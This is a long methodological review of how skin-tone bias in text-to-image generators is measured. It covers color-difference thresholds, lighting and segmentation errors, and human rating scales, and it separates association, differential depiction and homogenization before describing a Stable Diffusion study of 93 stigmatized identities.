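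Wilson and colleagues treat skin tones with a ΔE₀₀ below 5 as very similar or indistinguishable. They base this threshold on *Validating a Novel Device to Improve Skin Color Matching for Face Transplants* (Gornitsky, Saleh and colleagues, 2022), a study meant to help surgeons find a donor whose skin matches the patient's. Gornitsky's team photographed 100 people, scanned their skin with a handheld color sensor and formed 60 random pairs. Evaluators rated how alike the two people in each pair looked. Pairs with a larger ΔE₀₀, as measured by the sensor, tended to get lower ratings (rank correlation −0.85). Ratings dropped significantly once ΔE₀₀ exceeded 5, and the team recommended 5 as the upper limit for a match.

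A donor's skin can be a good match for a transplant and still look different from the patient's. Because donors are scarce, a surgeon may accept one whose skin is slightly but noticeably lighter. Lu and colleagues cite work on facial prostheses that measured visible and acceptable differences separately. Half the observers could see a difference at a ΔE*ab of about 1.1 for lighter skin and 1.6 for darker skin, and half still found the match acceptable at about 3.0 and 4.4. These figures use the simple formula, so they don't translate exactly into CIEDE2000, but they put the smallest visible difference far below 5.

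A single threshold also probably does not suit every skin tone. The observers in the prosthesis research accepted larger differences in darker skin. But when Hoffman, Park and colleagues (2020) showed 63 people pairs of skin colors on a screen, the participants were stricter about darker pairs. They were also stricter about lightness than about undertone, the red or yellow cast of the skin. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that how easily people see a difference does not directly determine whether they accept it.

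All these observers compared pairs of colors or people. Someone who sees one generated picture today and another next week would probably miss differences that are obvious side by side. A threshold of 5 may therefore be reasonable for judging which differences people notice in ordinary use, but no experiment cited here tested that.

Lighting alone can produce a difference of this size. If L* rises from 58 to 64 and a* and b* stay the same, ΔE₀₀ is 5.2. This exceeds the threshold of 5, so the largest shift in the relighting test would make one person's skin count as two noticeably different tones.

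### Distance to the average

Wilson and colleagues average L*, a* and b* over all the images for a prompt, then calculate how far each image's color is from that average. They use the mean of these distances to measure how varied the skin tones are. This is a sensible measure of spread, but the threshold of 5 comes from comparisons between pairs of people, and two faces can be much farther from each other in color than either is from the average.

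A set of pictures can vary visibly in skin tone even when every picture is within the threshold of 5 from the average. For example, a generator might make 50 pictures for one prompt, half with an L* of 56 and half with an L* of 64, all with the same a* and b*. Each picture is 4 points from the average L* of 60, so by the threshold the set has no visible variety. But any face in one half differs from any face in the other by 8 points, or 7.0 by the CIEDE2000 formula, and a viewer would notice the difference side by side.

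Real sets are usually less neatly divided. If the colors form a bell-shaped cloud around the average, two random images are typically √2, or about 1.4, times as far apart as one image is from the average. A mean distance of 4 then implies that pairs differ by about 5.7, and the mean distance would have to be below about 3.5 for the typical pair to be less than 5 apart. Researchers can compare two prompts without correcting for this factor if the clouds have a similar shape, because it applies equally to both sets. The factor matters when they turn a distance into a claim about what viewers can see.

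### Lighting, makeup and mistakes about skin

Thong and colleagues distinguish a person's apparent skin color in an image from the true color of their skin. Their method measures only the apparent color. They show celebrity photos in which dim light, light from one side, a color cast (an overall tint, such as the orange of an evening scene), makeup or flushed cheeks changed the apparent color.

A generated person has no true skin color, but the skin tone viewers perceive can still differ from the pixel values because viewers allow for lighting. People can usually tell a light-skinned man in a dark alley from a dark-skinned man in daylight, even if the pixels on their faces have similar values. If a generator tended to put homeless people in gloomy streets, their measured L* would fall, though viewers might not see their skin as darker. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Diffusion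 may light some stigmatized groups differently. Their prompts specify daylight and a neutral background, but a generator does not always follow such instructions.

Errors can also arise in finding the skin. The network that Wilson and colleagues used was trained on celebrity photos, and they note that it may work less well on generated images. Its training photos were closely related to those in CelebAMask-HQ, where only about 6 percent of faces have dark skin with a yellow hue. If the network misses more skin on such faces, or more often labels hair or clothing as skin, the error will differ between groups. To catch the worst failures, Wilson and colleagues excluded images in which the network labeled less than 10 percent of the picture as skin. That rule could also remove correctly labeled images of people who are far from the camera or mostly covered, and some prompts probably produce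 more of these images than others.

Visible stigmas such as psoriasis, scars and tattoos are part of the skin, so even a perfect skin mask includes them. A red patch of psoriasis lowers the hue angle, and a dark tattoo lowers L* unless its pixels fall into one of the two groups that the program discards. Psoriasis itself may therefore account for part of the difference between pictures of people with psoriasis and control pictures.

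To reduce the effect of lighting, Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, an audit of two commercial generators, corrected every image before measuring it. The program first evened out the contrast in L* and blended the result half and half with the original, to avoid exaggerating the texture of the face. It then applied white balance, a correction for the color of the light. It excluded the face, treated the brightest pixels of the background as white, and adjusted the red, green and blue values of the whole picture to match. A common method of white balance assumes that the average color of a picture should be gray, but in a portrait this would remove some of the face's natural warmth, because the face fills much of the frame.

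This works if the brightest part of the background is white. A background with RGB values of 250, 240 and 220 could be a white wall lit by a warm lamp, in which case the correction is right. It could also be a cream-colored wall in neutral light, and then the correction makes the skin bluer than it should be. Scaling the three channels to make that wall neutral would move the tan from the earlier example from a hue angle of about 57° to about 51°, and so from "yellow" to "red". The contrast step also alters the lightness that the researcher wants to measure, so L* values from corrected and uncorrected images are not directly comparable.

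Balestri also used a more precise mask, which follows 468 points on the face and cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. It cannot cut out blush or contouring, because these lie on the skin. This makeup adds redness and warmth, so it can shift the measured tone of a whole group if a generator puts it on most women and few men.

Another remedy is to estimate skin color with a trained model instead of reading it directly from the pixels. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) consider pixel values too noisy for photos taken in varied light. They used a company's proprietary model, trained on faces whose skin had also been measured with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records how much light the skin reflects at each wavelength. Such a model can learn to correct for lighting. However, in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*,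 Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) found that two measuring instruments gave different ITA values for the same 52 people. With generated faces, nobody can check the model's estimate, because there is no skin to measure.

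## Skin-tone scales and human ratings

Researchers can ask people to judge skin tone instead of computing it from pixels. A rater usually looks at a picture and picks the closest match from a short row of colors. Unlike simple pixel arithmetic, people can allow for shadows and makeup, but they also react to things other than color.

### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Dermatologists developed it to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet light during phototherapy, a treatment for psoriasis and other skin diseases. They assigned a type based on a person's skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn, so two people with the same skin color could belong to different types. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues explain in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) that the scale began with four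 types. Types V and VI came later, to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Critics say the scale still favors light skin.

Computer vision researchers adopted the six Fitzpatrick types but assigned them differently. Arun Vemury, who directs a biometrics center at the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that a type properly comes from a questionnaire or a doctor's assessment, whereas these researchers had raters judge pigmentation from pictures. A photo doesn't show how easily someone burns, and the question doesn't apply to a generated person. An audit that finds a generator mostly produces "type II" skin has therefore measured only how light the skin looks.

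The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-tone scale for judging skin color, which Google adopted in May 2022. Ten tones are a compromise. An older chart by Felix von Luschan has 36, but Schumann and colleagues argue that raters have trouble telling that many apart.

In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024) asked 2,214 people in the United States to compare three scales: Fitzpatrick, Monk and the 40 shades of the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty. Participants found the Fitzpatrick scale the least inclusive, especially if they were women, had darker skin or belonged to a racial minority. The team found no significant difference between Monk's ten tones and Fenty's 40 in how well people felt represented. This is a good reason to prefer the Monk scale to the Fitzpatrick scale, but people who feel represented by a scale can still use it inaccurately.

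### Agreement between raters

Schumann's team, which included Monk, tested whether people use the Monk scale consistently. They photographed 19 people, who together covered all ten tones, in different poses and lighting. They took all the pictures of each person within four hours so that a tan could not develop between pictures. Monk decided the correct tone for each person.

Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States rated one well-lit picture of each person and, about a week later, one in more difficult light. The team chose photographers because dermatologists in a pilot study had tried to guess the color of skin hidden under clothing. Within each country, the photographers agreed with one another significantly more than expected by chance in both kinds of light.

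Indian and American photographers' ratings differed significantly for three of 38 test images. In the examples Schumann and colleagues describe, the Indian photographers chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans chose 5 to 7. This is weak evidence on its own, because 38 comparisons could produce about two significant differences by chance. But the team also found systematic regional differences among a much larger group of trained crowd workers in five regions. They advise researchers to recruit raters from several places and collect more ratings per image.

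Schumann and colleagues conclude that trained raters can match Monk's judgments reliably, even in difficult light. But Monk's judgments are themselves one person's impressions of photos. If nearly everyone sees a certain kind of face as darker than it is, raters will agree with one another and with Monk, and all will be wrong. To detect such an error, researchers need to measure the skin itself.

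### Ratings checked against a colorimeter

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*. They measured skin with a colorimeter, a handheld sensor that lights a small patch of skin with its own lamps and records the color, so the reading does not depend on the room's lighting or a camera.

Cook and colleagues took readings on both hands and both sides of the face. The two sides of one person's face differed by a ΔE of 3.5 on average, using the simple distance formula, and the two hands by 3.3. They treat 3.5 as the smallest error to expect from a human rater. A color difference of 3 or 4 between two generated faces is no larger than one often finds on a single real face, which gives some context for the threshold of 5 used by Wilson and colleagues, although they use a different formula.

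The team also built its own scale, the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale, from 2,517 earlier facial measurements. They spaced ten tones evenly in lightness, from an L* of 70 down to 20, and gave each the hue and intensity typical of real skin at that lightness. Cook and colleagues say it is not publicly known how Monk chose his ten colors.

In the first of two experiments, 1,747 volunteers rated their own skin on all three scales. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings a statistical model explained using measured skin color, race and, for the two color scales, test conditions. It also shows the change in measured lightness that corresponded to one step on each scale. The last column gives the difference between Black and White volunteers' ratings at equal measured lightness, converted to L* units.

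| Scale | Steps | Variation explained | L* units per step | Black–White difference (L* units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 6 | 30% | 14.7 | 4.7 |
| Monk | 10 | 57% | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Colorimetric | 10 | 61% | 4.9 | 6.0 |

The Fitzpatrick scale was by far the least sensitive to color. The volunteers' measured lightness ran from about 30 to 70, which covers fewer than three Fitzpatrick steps. One step on the Monk scale was 7.4 L* units. Schumann and colleagues count ratings one step apart as close agreement, but those raters may disagree about lightness by more than the largest shift in the relighting test of Thong and colleagues.

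The Monk scale's lighter tones (1 to 5) were also a poor match for the skin of the people who chose them, with a higher average color error than on the colorimetric scale. This matters for audits that convert pixel values to Monk tones, as Balestri does, because a light-skinned face may not be close in color to any of the tones. The results also look like human ratings, although no person has judged the picture.

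Test conditions had surprisingly large effects on the ratings. Volunteers who saw the scale on a white background rated themselves about one step (5.5 L* units) lighter on the colorimetric scale than those who saw it on gray, probably because a swatch looks darker against white, so people choose a lighter one to match their skin. Moving the experiment to another test site changed the ratings by almost 3 units. Two audits that use the same scale may therefore disagree because their raters saw it on different web pages.

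White volunteers rated themselves lighter than other volunteers whose skin was equally light. On the Monk scale, the difference between Black and White volunteers was more than one step. No camera was involved and the volunteers could look at their own hands, so photographic effects such as poor lighting cannot explain the difference.

### Race and exposure in photographs

For the second experiment, Cook and colleagues chose photos of eight people, four Black and four White. Each group included men and women and covered a wide range of skin lightness. Each person had been photographed with three cameras on the same day. Each of the 1,523 raters saw one randomly chosen photo of each person and picked the tone that best matched the person's complexion. Half of the raters used the Monk scale and half used the colorimetric scale.

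Raters saw the Black subjects as darker than White subjects of the same measured lightness. The difference was 2.2 steps on the colorimetric scale (13.3 L* units) and 2.1 steps on the Monk scale (17.6 L* units). On the colorimetric scale, average ratings were below 4 for every photo of a White person and above 4 for every photo of a Black person, even though the two groups overlapped in measured lightness. Ratings on the Monk scale split the same way at about 5.

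Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all showed this bias. Black raters' ratings were only 2 to 3 L* units lighter than White raters' ratings. The bias remained even though each photo had about 250 ratings on each scale from a diverse group, so Cook and colleagues doubt Schumann and colleagues' advice about recruiting more raters from more places. Agreement was also high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.81 to 0.92 depending on the scale and camera, where 1 means that all raters give a person the same rating.

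The direction of the race effect is much more certain than its size. The statistical model uses five properties of each subject (lightness, hue, color intensity, gender and race), and with only eight subjects it could fit the data closely even if the true relationship were different. The reported margin of error for the colorimetric scale, about plus or minus 0.15 steps, mostly reflects the large number of raters, and another eight faces might give quite a different figure. Only two pairs of subjects match a Black and a White person of similar lightness, but in both pairs raters of every race saw the White person as lighter. Cook and colleagues also cite an experiment by Levin and Banaji in which the perceived race of grayscale faces changed how light they looked.

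It isn't clear why this happens. Raters may expect Black people to have dark skin and see what they expect. They may also be reacting to the face itself. Cook and colleagues cite other research that found that darker lips make the surrounding skin look darker. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the subjects' race and features varied together.

Raters did much better at allowing for differences between cameras. One camera's pictures were on average 21.7 L* units darker than another's pictures of the same people. Software that read lightness from the pixels would have recorded that whole difference, but the ratings became darker by the equivalent of only 3.9 L* units on the colorimetric scale and 2.4 on the Monk scale. Raters evidently recognized that a picture was underexposed and corrected for most of the difference.

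### Ratings or pixels for generated images

Human raters correct for a photo's exposure, but the race they perceive influences their judgment of skin color. Software that only averages skin pixels is unaffected by perceived race, but it measures skin as darker when the photo is darker.

Pixel measurements and human ratings could therefore give different results for the same generated pictures. If a generator only dimmed the light, the pixel values would suggest darker skin, but raters would probably see little change. Raters would probably report darker skin in the pictures of people with a criminal record if more of those people had hair and facial features that viewers associate with Black people, even if the lighting and skin pixels matched those of the control pictures.

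For real photos, Cook and colleagues can call the effect of race an error because they have a colorimeter reading to compare with the ratings. No such reading exists for a generated person. If viewers see a generated man as dark-skinned, partly because they take him to be Black, that impression is what could reinforce a stereotype about dark-skinned people. Ratings are therefore the better proxy for what a viewer takes from a picture. Wilson and colleagues write that measurements of skin tone should reflect human perception, because how people interpret an image depends on how they perceive it. But they chose pixel measurements because rating scales can be unreliable and often represent dark skin poorly, and because software gives the same result every time.

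Ratings have a serious drawback for this purpose because a person's apparent race can affect how dark raters judge their skin to be. If raters see people with HIV as two steps darker than the control, a researcher cannot tell whether the generator changed the skin or the apparent race. Comparison with control pictures removes a bias that affects both sets equally, such as the effect of a white background, but it does not remove the race effect if the mix of apparent races differs between the sets. Raters also look at skin more deliberately than someone scrolling past a picture.

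Using both pixel measurements and human ratings on the same images would help explain differences between them. If the pixel values differ and the ratings don't, lighting is a likely cause. If only the ratings differ, the researcher should look at the facial features. Hue still has to be measured from pixels, because the Monk and colorimetric scales run from light to dark and capture almost none of the variation between red and yellow. In the self-rating experiment, a one-step change in rating corresponded to a difference of more than 30° in hue angle, while the volunteers' hue angles spanned only about 45°.

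### Red and yellow undertones

Wilson and colleagues treat darker skin and less red skin as signs that a person is more likely to face discrimination. They base the claim about redness on Branigan, Nunez and colleagues (2023). *Variation in Skin Red and Yellow Undertone* examined whether observers perceive undertones consistently and whether people associate them with discrimination. It used survey data with CIELAB measurements of skin and a two-dimensional color scale, which can record undertone separately from lightness.

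Respondents perceived undertones consistently. Lightness was the strongest and most consistent predictor of the discrimination they expected. Yellower skin was also associated with a higher expected likelihood of discrimination in certain social settings, even after controlling for lightness.

Branigan and colleagues measured expectations of discrimination, not discrimination itself, such as how often landlords turned away people with yellower skin. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that people with yellower skin "are more likely to experience discrimination". The expectations may be accurate, since people see a good deal of discrimination in their lives. But respondents might also have taken yellower skin as a sign that someone was Asian or Latino and answered on that basis. Controlling for lightness would not rule this out.

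Another difference is that the finding concerns yellowness, while Wilson and colleagues measure hue angle, which also rises when skin becomes less red. For example, if a face's a* (redness) falls from 12 to 9 while its b* (yellowness) stays at 18, its hue angle rises from 56.3° to 63.4°. The finding about yellowness may not apply to such a change.

The social meaning of undertones probably also varies between countries. In *Cross-cultural comparison of the influence of skin-color change on facial impressions*, Japanese observers rated redder faces better on almost every quality, and Chinese and Thai observers also tended to see them as healthier, but Caucasian observers associated yellowish faces with positive impressions in some cases. These ratings do not measure how people treat those with redder or yellower skin, but they make it risky to assume that viewers everywhere see a shift from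 red to yellow as a disadvantage.

Branigan and colleagues' result is still relevant to representational harm. If viewers expect people with yellower skin to meet more discrimination, then undertone carries some social meaning for them, and a generator that gives a stigmatized group yellower skin could draw on that meaning. The evidence supports this claim for some settings, but it does not justify treating a higher hue angle as equivalent to darker skin when predicting discrimination.

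## Association, differential depiction and homogenization

"Skin-tone bias" can mean at least three things, all of which Wilson and colleagues call "bias." A generator may regularly pair a stigmatized identity with a particular skin tone (association). It may give people with the identity different skin tones from people shown without a stigmatized identity (differential depiction). It may also make one group more alike in skin tone than another (homogenization). A generator can do one of these without the others, so evidence for one does not establish the rest.

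Wilson and colleagues describe the distinction in words, and the formulas below are one way to express it mathematically. The formulas use lightness, but the same calculations work for hue.

### Formulas for the three claims

To measure association, a researcher chooses a range of skin tones T and calculates how often people with identity s fall in it:

A(s, T) = n(s, T) / n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of pictures generated for the identity, and n(s, T) is the number of those with skin in the range. Thong and colleagues count skin with an L* of 60 or less as dark. If 45 of 50 pictures of homeless people fall in that range, the association is 0.9. The calculation uses only the pictures for one prompt, so it cannot show whether the word "homeless" affected the skin tone.

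The share also measures only how many of the homeless people pictured are dark-skinned, while a stereotype about dark-skinned people concerns how many of them are homeless. That second share depends on which prompts people use. In an experiment with equally many pictures for each of 93 stigmas and one control prompt, 93 of every 94 pictures show someone with a stigma, so nearly all the dark-skinned people pictured have one because of the design. To find out how often dark-skinned people have a stigma in the pictures the public sees, researchers would need records of what users request.

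Differential depiction is a difference between two averages:

D(s) = L̄(s) − L̄(c)

L̄(s) is the mean lightness for the identity, and L̄(c) is the mean for the control prompt. A negative D means that the generator gives people with the identity darker skin, on average, than people generated from the control prompt. D can miss a change, however, because it is zero if half the people generated for an identity are darker and the other half are equally lighter.

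Homogenization is a difference in spread, which the standard deviation (SD) can measure:

H(s) = SD(s) − SD(r)

A negative value means the group varies less than the reference r, which can be the control prompt, another group or photos of real people. A researcher can cover lightness and hue together by replacing the standard deviation with Wilson and colleagues' mean ΔE from the average color.

Google's report on its generator *Imagen 3* (2024) uses a simpler measure, the percentage of prompts that give homogeneous results for perceived skin tone on the Monk scale. This helps find prompts that always produce the same kind of person. But the percentage alone doesn't show whether the generator homogenizes some groups more than others.

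### How the claims come apart

One calculation cannot replace another, as an invented example shows. Suppose one generator makes three pictures for a control prompt and three for each of two stigmatized groups, while a second generator gives every person it depicts the same skin tone.

| Pictures | L* values | Dark (L* of 60 or less) | Difference in mean, D | Difference in spread, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
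| Control | 50, 60, 70 | 2 of 3 | | |
| Group A | 40, 50, 60 | 3 of 3 | −10 | 0 |
| Group B | 58, 60, 62 | 2 of 3 | 0 | −8 |
| Second generator, control | 45, 45, 45 | 3 of 3 | | |
| Second generator, any group | 45, 45, 45 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |

Group A is darker than the control but just as varied. The three people in Group B look nearly alike, but an audit that checked only the average skin tone and the share of dark skin would find nothing wrong, because both match the control. Group B's association depends on the range the researcher picks. A range of 55 to 65 includes all three Group B pictures but only one of the three control pictures.

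The second generator gives everyone dark skin, so it treats no group differently, but anyone who asks it for people with a criminal record will see only dark-skinned people. The score that Wang and colleagues used for image captions would be zero here, because it subtracts the association expected by chance and dark skin is equally common in every group. Whether the pairing could mislead viewers probably depends on what else they see. A reader who comes across one of the crime pictures on a news site can't tell that the program makes everybody dark-skinned, whereas someone who also generates doctors and brides can notice it.

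For the same generator, measured homogenization also depends heavily on the reference. L* does not vary at all within its groups or its control, so the groups are not homogenized relative to the control. But L* has a standard deviation of about 10 in the Chicago Face Database, so every group is severely homogenized compared with real faces.

### From the claims to harm

An association between dark skin and a devalued trait could support a claim of stereotyping. On its own, it cannot show that the generator depicts the identity differently from other identities, or that the images differ from the real population.

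Differential depiction is stronger evidence that the generator has learned something about the identity, because only the wording of the prompt changed. Skin that is darker than in the control pictures may stereotype or demean a group, while lighter skin may erase its dark-skinned members. But if the generator makes "a person" light-skinned by default, pictures that differ from the control may depict the group more accurately than pictures that match it.

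Homogenization can involve both erasure and stereotyping, as *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues about language model output. For racial and ethnic identities, it can also involve reification.

Homogenization may not harm every group equally. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared answers from four language models with those of real people and found the models' answers less varied on nearly every measure. The paper argues that this is especially harmful to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional, such as Black people. A measure of spread doesn't capture this difference in harm. For example, L* (lightness) values of 28, 30 and 32 have the same standard deviation as 78, 80 and 82, but images that give all drug dealers dark skin would raise different concerns from images that give all people with depression light skin.

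### Seeing other groups as more alike

The idea of homogenization as a bias comes from social psychology. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, cite studies that found this for gender, age, race, politics and college majors. Members of lower-status groups, however, often see their own group as more uniform than the dominant one, so people in general seem to see members of lower-status groups as more alike.

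Lee and colleagues also cite research in which people who saw a group as more varied showed less prejudice and discrimination toward it. This is probably the best reason to take uniform depictions seriously. But skin tone is only one of the ways members of a group vary, so greater variety in skin tone might not have the same effect.

To look for a similar bias in a language model, Lee and colleagues had ChatGPT write 52,000 texts of about 30 words, such as stories and biographies, about men and women from four American racial or ethnic groups. Another model converted each text into a vector. The team then calculated how similar two texts were from the angle between their vectors u and v:

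cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans, by 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations respectively. The difference between women and men was only about 0.04. ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to a minority, but this did not fully explain the greater similarity, because the texts about minorities were also more alike within the same topic.

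Wilson and colleagues take their example of homogenization from *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals* (Lee and Jeon, 2024). Lee and Jeon gave three models pairs of computer-generated faces. Human raters had judged one face in each pair to look more typically Black. The models wrote 50 stories about each face. Stories about the more typically Black faces were more alike in all three models, but only by 0.04 to 0.15 standard deviations. In two of the models, the effect came almost entirely from the women's faces.

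This is weak support for a claim about skin tone. The faces in each pair also differed in other features, and the 499,000 comparisons per model came from only 40 faces. Lee and Jeon also mention a related study using photos of real people that found no significant effect. All these experiments measured variety in stories, and a model could write repetitive stories about a group while an image generator gave that group a full range of skin tones.

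Even for text, the bias may depend on the method. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) avoided converting texts into vectors by having GPT-4 complete sentences with a single word or expression. It measured variety with the probability of differentiation, the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ:

PD = 1 − Σ p_i²

where p_i is the share of answers of type i. Across five studies, the bias changed with small and arbitrary changes to the prompt. The earlier findings may therefore partly reflect the models that turned texts into vectors. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, again used vectors and found the racial bias in five of six newer models. They could not trace it to how much chance enters into each choice of word, which may be why making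 a model's choices more random had not removed the bias in earlier work.

Researchers can apply the probability of differentiation (PD) to skin-tone categories. If 80 percent of a group has light skin, 10 percent medium and 10 percent dark, PD is 0.34, compared with 0.67 for equal thirds. The formula ignores how far apart the categories are, so a difference between neighboring Monk tones counts as much as one between the lightest and the darkest.

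Measuring skin tone from pixels doesn't require an encoder, so it avoids one of the objections to the text experiments. The problem of wording remains, because Wilson and colleagues used one sentence template for every stigma.

Similarity scores for whole pictures again depend on the encoder. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) defines a "homogeneity gap" as the average similarity of pictures within a group minus their average similarity to pictures in other groups. This mixes differential depiction with homogenization, because a group that looks very different from the others can have a large gap even if its pictures are just as varied. The similarity within each group is easier to interpret, and in all three generators tested it was highest for people the method classified as Black.

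### Choosing a baseline

A control prompt is the best baseline for testing whether naming an identity changes the picture, but it includes the generator's default skin tone. Wilson and colleagues rely on a single control prompt with 50 pictures per model. If those pictures were unusually varied, all 93 stigmas would look more homogenized, and the number that fell below the control would be too high. Using several control prompts with different wording would make this less likely.

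Wilson and colleagues use photos of real people from the Chicago Face Database, CelebAMask-HQ and FFHQ as a baseline. The standard deviation of L* in these collections is 10.1, 10.7 and 12.0, respectively. None of them records who has a stigma, so the comparison can show only whether generated people vary less than photographed people in general. Wilson and colleagues argue that the true gap must be larger than their comparison suggests, because the collections contain too few people with dark, yellowish skin.

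That is plausible, but lighting could exaggerate the gap. Lighting varies between FFHQ photos, which increases the spread in L* even when skin tone is the same. Images generated from a prompt that specifies "daylight" and a "neutral background" should vary less, even if the people in them are equally diverse. The Chicago portraits are the fairer comparison for lightness because they were taken under controlled conditions.

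Another option is to compare the pictures with a real population. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) calls this proportional representation and cites Naik and Nushi (2023), who found that pictures of only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 percent of US workforce statistics.

A census usually records race rather than skin tone. To test whether language models can follow statistical targets, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) used US census shares for the people in image prompts, including 57.46 percent White, 20.02 percent Hispanic and 12.63 percent Black. Hispanic people can have almost any skin tone, so that target does not specify the skin tone of a fifth of the people. Wan and colleagues cite a comparison that also sets skin tone against race: Stable Diffusion gave more than 80 percent of "inmates" dark skin, while people of color made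 up less than half of US prisoners. The difference suggests exaggeration but does not show how much, because many people of color have light skin.

A target of equal shares requires no statistics. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses equal shares by default, although it allows other targets. The share each group should get depends on the categories. If researchers divide skin into light and dark, half the people should be dark-skinned, but if they add a medium category, only a third should be. Equal shares make little sense when the prompt gives information about skin tone, as Gemini's dark-skinned German soldiers showed. Wan and colleagues also point out that diverse pictures don't guarantee inclusion, which depends on whether users feel that they belong and that the pictures represent them.

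*Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) lets the reference change with the prompt. If the prompt asks for an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, a men's tournament, the measure would not penalize a generator for showing no women. The paper identifies the choice of reference as a main challenge and proposes sampling from a curated collection of images with "ideal representation statistics", which leaves the curator to decide what is ideal.

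### Targets that the user declares

Nizam and Davis (2026) argue in *Who Defines Fairness?* that no single target suits every purpose, so users should choose one and state it openly. Their system lets a user ask for equal shares, shares based on national or global statistics, or any other mix. When the user chooses statistics, the language model GPT-4o supplies the figures with sources and a confidence score. In one example, its figures for doctors were 55.2 percent White, 19.7 percent Asian, 5.8 percent Black and 19.3 percent other.

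The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the N pictures among the prompts, so that group i, with target share q_i, gets about q_i · N pictures. The generator does not change. When the language model finds no reliable statistics, the system uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick types as the target. Nizam and Davis also do this for "a person with a criminal record", rejecting arrest figures as a target because they reflect policing as well as crime.

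To test the system, they generated 6,600 pictures for 30 occupations and six other descriptions, using a version of Stable Diffusion tuned for realistic photos. They made 50 pictures with each original prompt and 50 for each target. Software estimated skin tone from the individual typology angle and sorted the faces into Fitzpatrick types. Nizam and Davis define the distance from the target as

E = Σ (p_i − q_i)²

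where p_i is the share of pictures that ended up in skin-tone group i.

With the original prompts, 69 percent of the people in high-status occupations had Type II skin and fewer than 2 percent had Types V or VI. In low-status occupations, more than 48 percent had Types V or VI. When the system aimed for equal shares of the racial and ethnic groups, Type II fell to 27 percent in high-status occupations, and Types V and VI rose to 30 percent. The average distance from an even split between light, medium and dark skin fell by 77 percent, and by 69 to 91 percent in three other generators. The percentages are safer to use than the distances, which don't seem to follow the formula. The shares reported for high-status occupations imply a distance of at least 0.22, but the reported distance is 0.179.

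The original prompt for "a person suspected of a crime" produced mostly images of people with darker skin (Types IV to VI). When the target was an equal share for each of the six skin types, each type came within 2 percentage points of one sixth. This shows that the system can control skin tone, which is not very surprising because its prompts specify the skin type.

But asking for variety does not always work. Two older methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, produced a less even split than no intervention, because most of the people came out dark-skinned. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in the training data often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so a request for dark skin has a much stronger effect. Anyone who declares a target therefore still has to measure the pictures.

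A set of generated pictures can meet its target for racial shares and still homogenize the groups within it. As a stress test, Nizam and Davis set a target of 80 percent Black, 10 percent Indian, 5 percent White and 5 percent Asian people. Of the 50 pictures, 43 showed Type VI skin, the darkest, and none showed Types IV or V. About 40 pictures must have come from the prompt for Black people, so at least 33 of those showed Type VI skin. The racial shares may have matched the target exactly, but the pictures showed Black people with almost no variety in skin tone.

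A declared target lets critics see what the user intended and object to it. Without one, a researcher can call almost any pattern a stereotype. Nizam and Davis describe the original pictures for their two poverty prompts as consistent with common stereotypes, yet they report in an appendix that lighter skin dominated those pictures. Bianchi and colleagues call the opposite pattern, dark skin for "a poor person", a stereotype.

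Pictures with accurate proportions could still give viewers a false belief about dark-skinned people. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, 200 of them dark-skinned, and 50 residents have a criminal record, 20 of them dark-skinned. A generator that shows 40 percent of people with a record as dark-skinned matches the town's proportion. But its pictures of people with a record show dark skin twice as often as it occurs in the whole town, and they leave out the 180 dark-skinned residents who have no record.

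## The experiment on 93 stigmatized identities

Wilson and colleagues tested whether newer versions of Stable Diffusion depict stigmatized people better than older ones. They found that the largest version they tested, Stable Diffusion XL, gives stigmatized people darker and more uniform skin than version 1.5 does, and concluded that the bias had become worse. Their published averages support only part of that conclusion, because most of the change also appears in pictures of "a person" with no stigma. A few identities, above all poverty, do stand out sharply.

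### Prompts, versions and measurements

For psoriasis, the prompt began "a full color, front-facing photo of a person who has psoriasis" and ended with the instructions about background and daylight. The prompts for the other identities used the same sentence, with "is" or "does" instead of "has" where needed. The experiment produced 50 images for each of the 93 identities and one control prompt in each of three versions, for a total of 14,100 images.

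Wilson and colleagues left the generators on their default settings. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 made images of 512 by 512 pixels, and XL made them at 1024 by 1024. The team shrank the XL images to find the skin but measured its color at full size. After dropping images with less than 10 percent skin, they computed each image's lightness (L*), hue angle (h*) and color difference (ΔE) from the average for that prompt.

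The study's four experiments all analyze the same images. Experiment 1 compares average lightness and hue across the three versions. Experiment 2 compares the spread of skin tones with that in photos of real faces. Experiment 3 uses ΔE to compare the variety within stigmatized identities with that in the control images. Experiment 4 covers the seven racial and ethnic identities.

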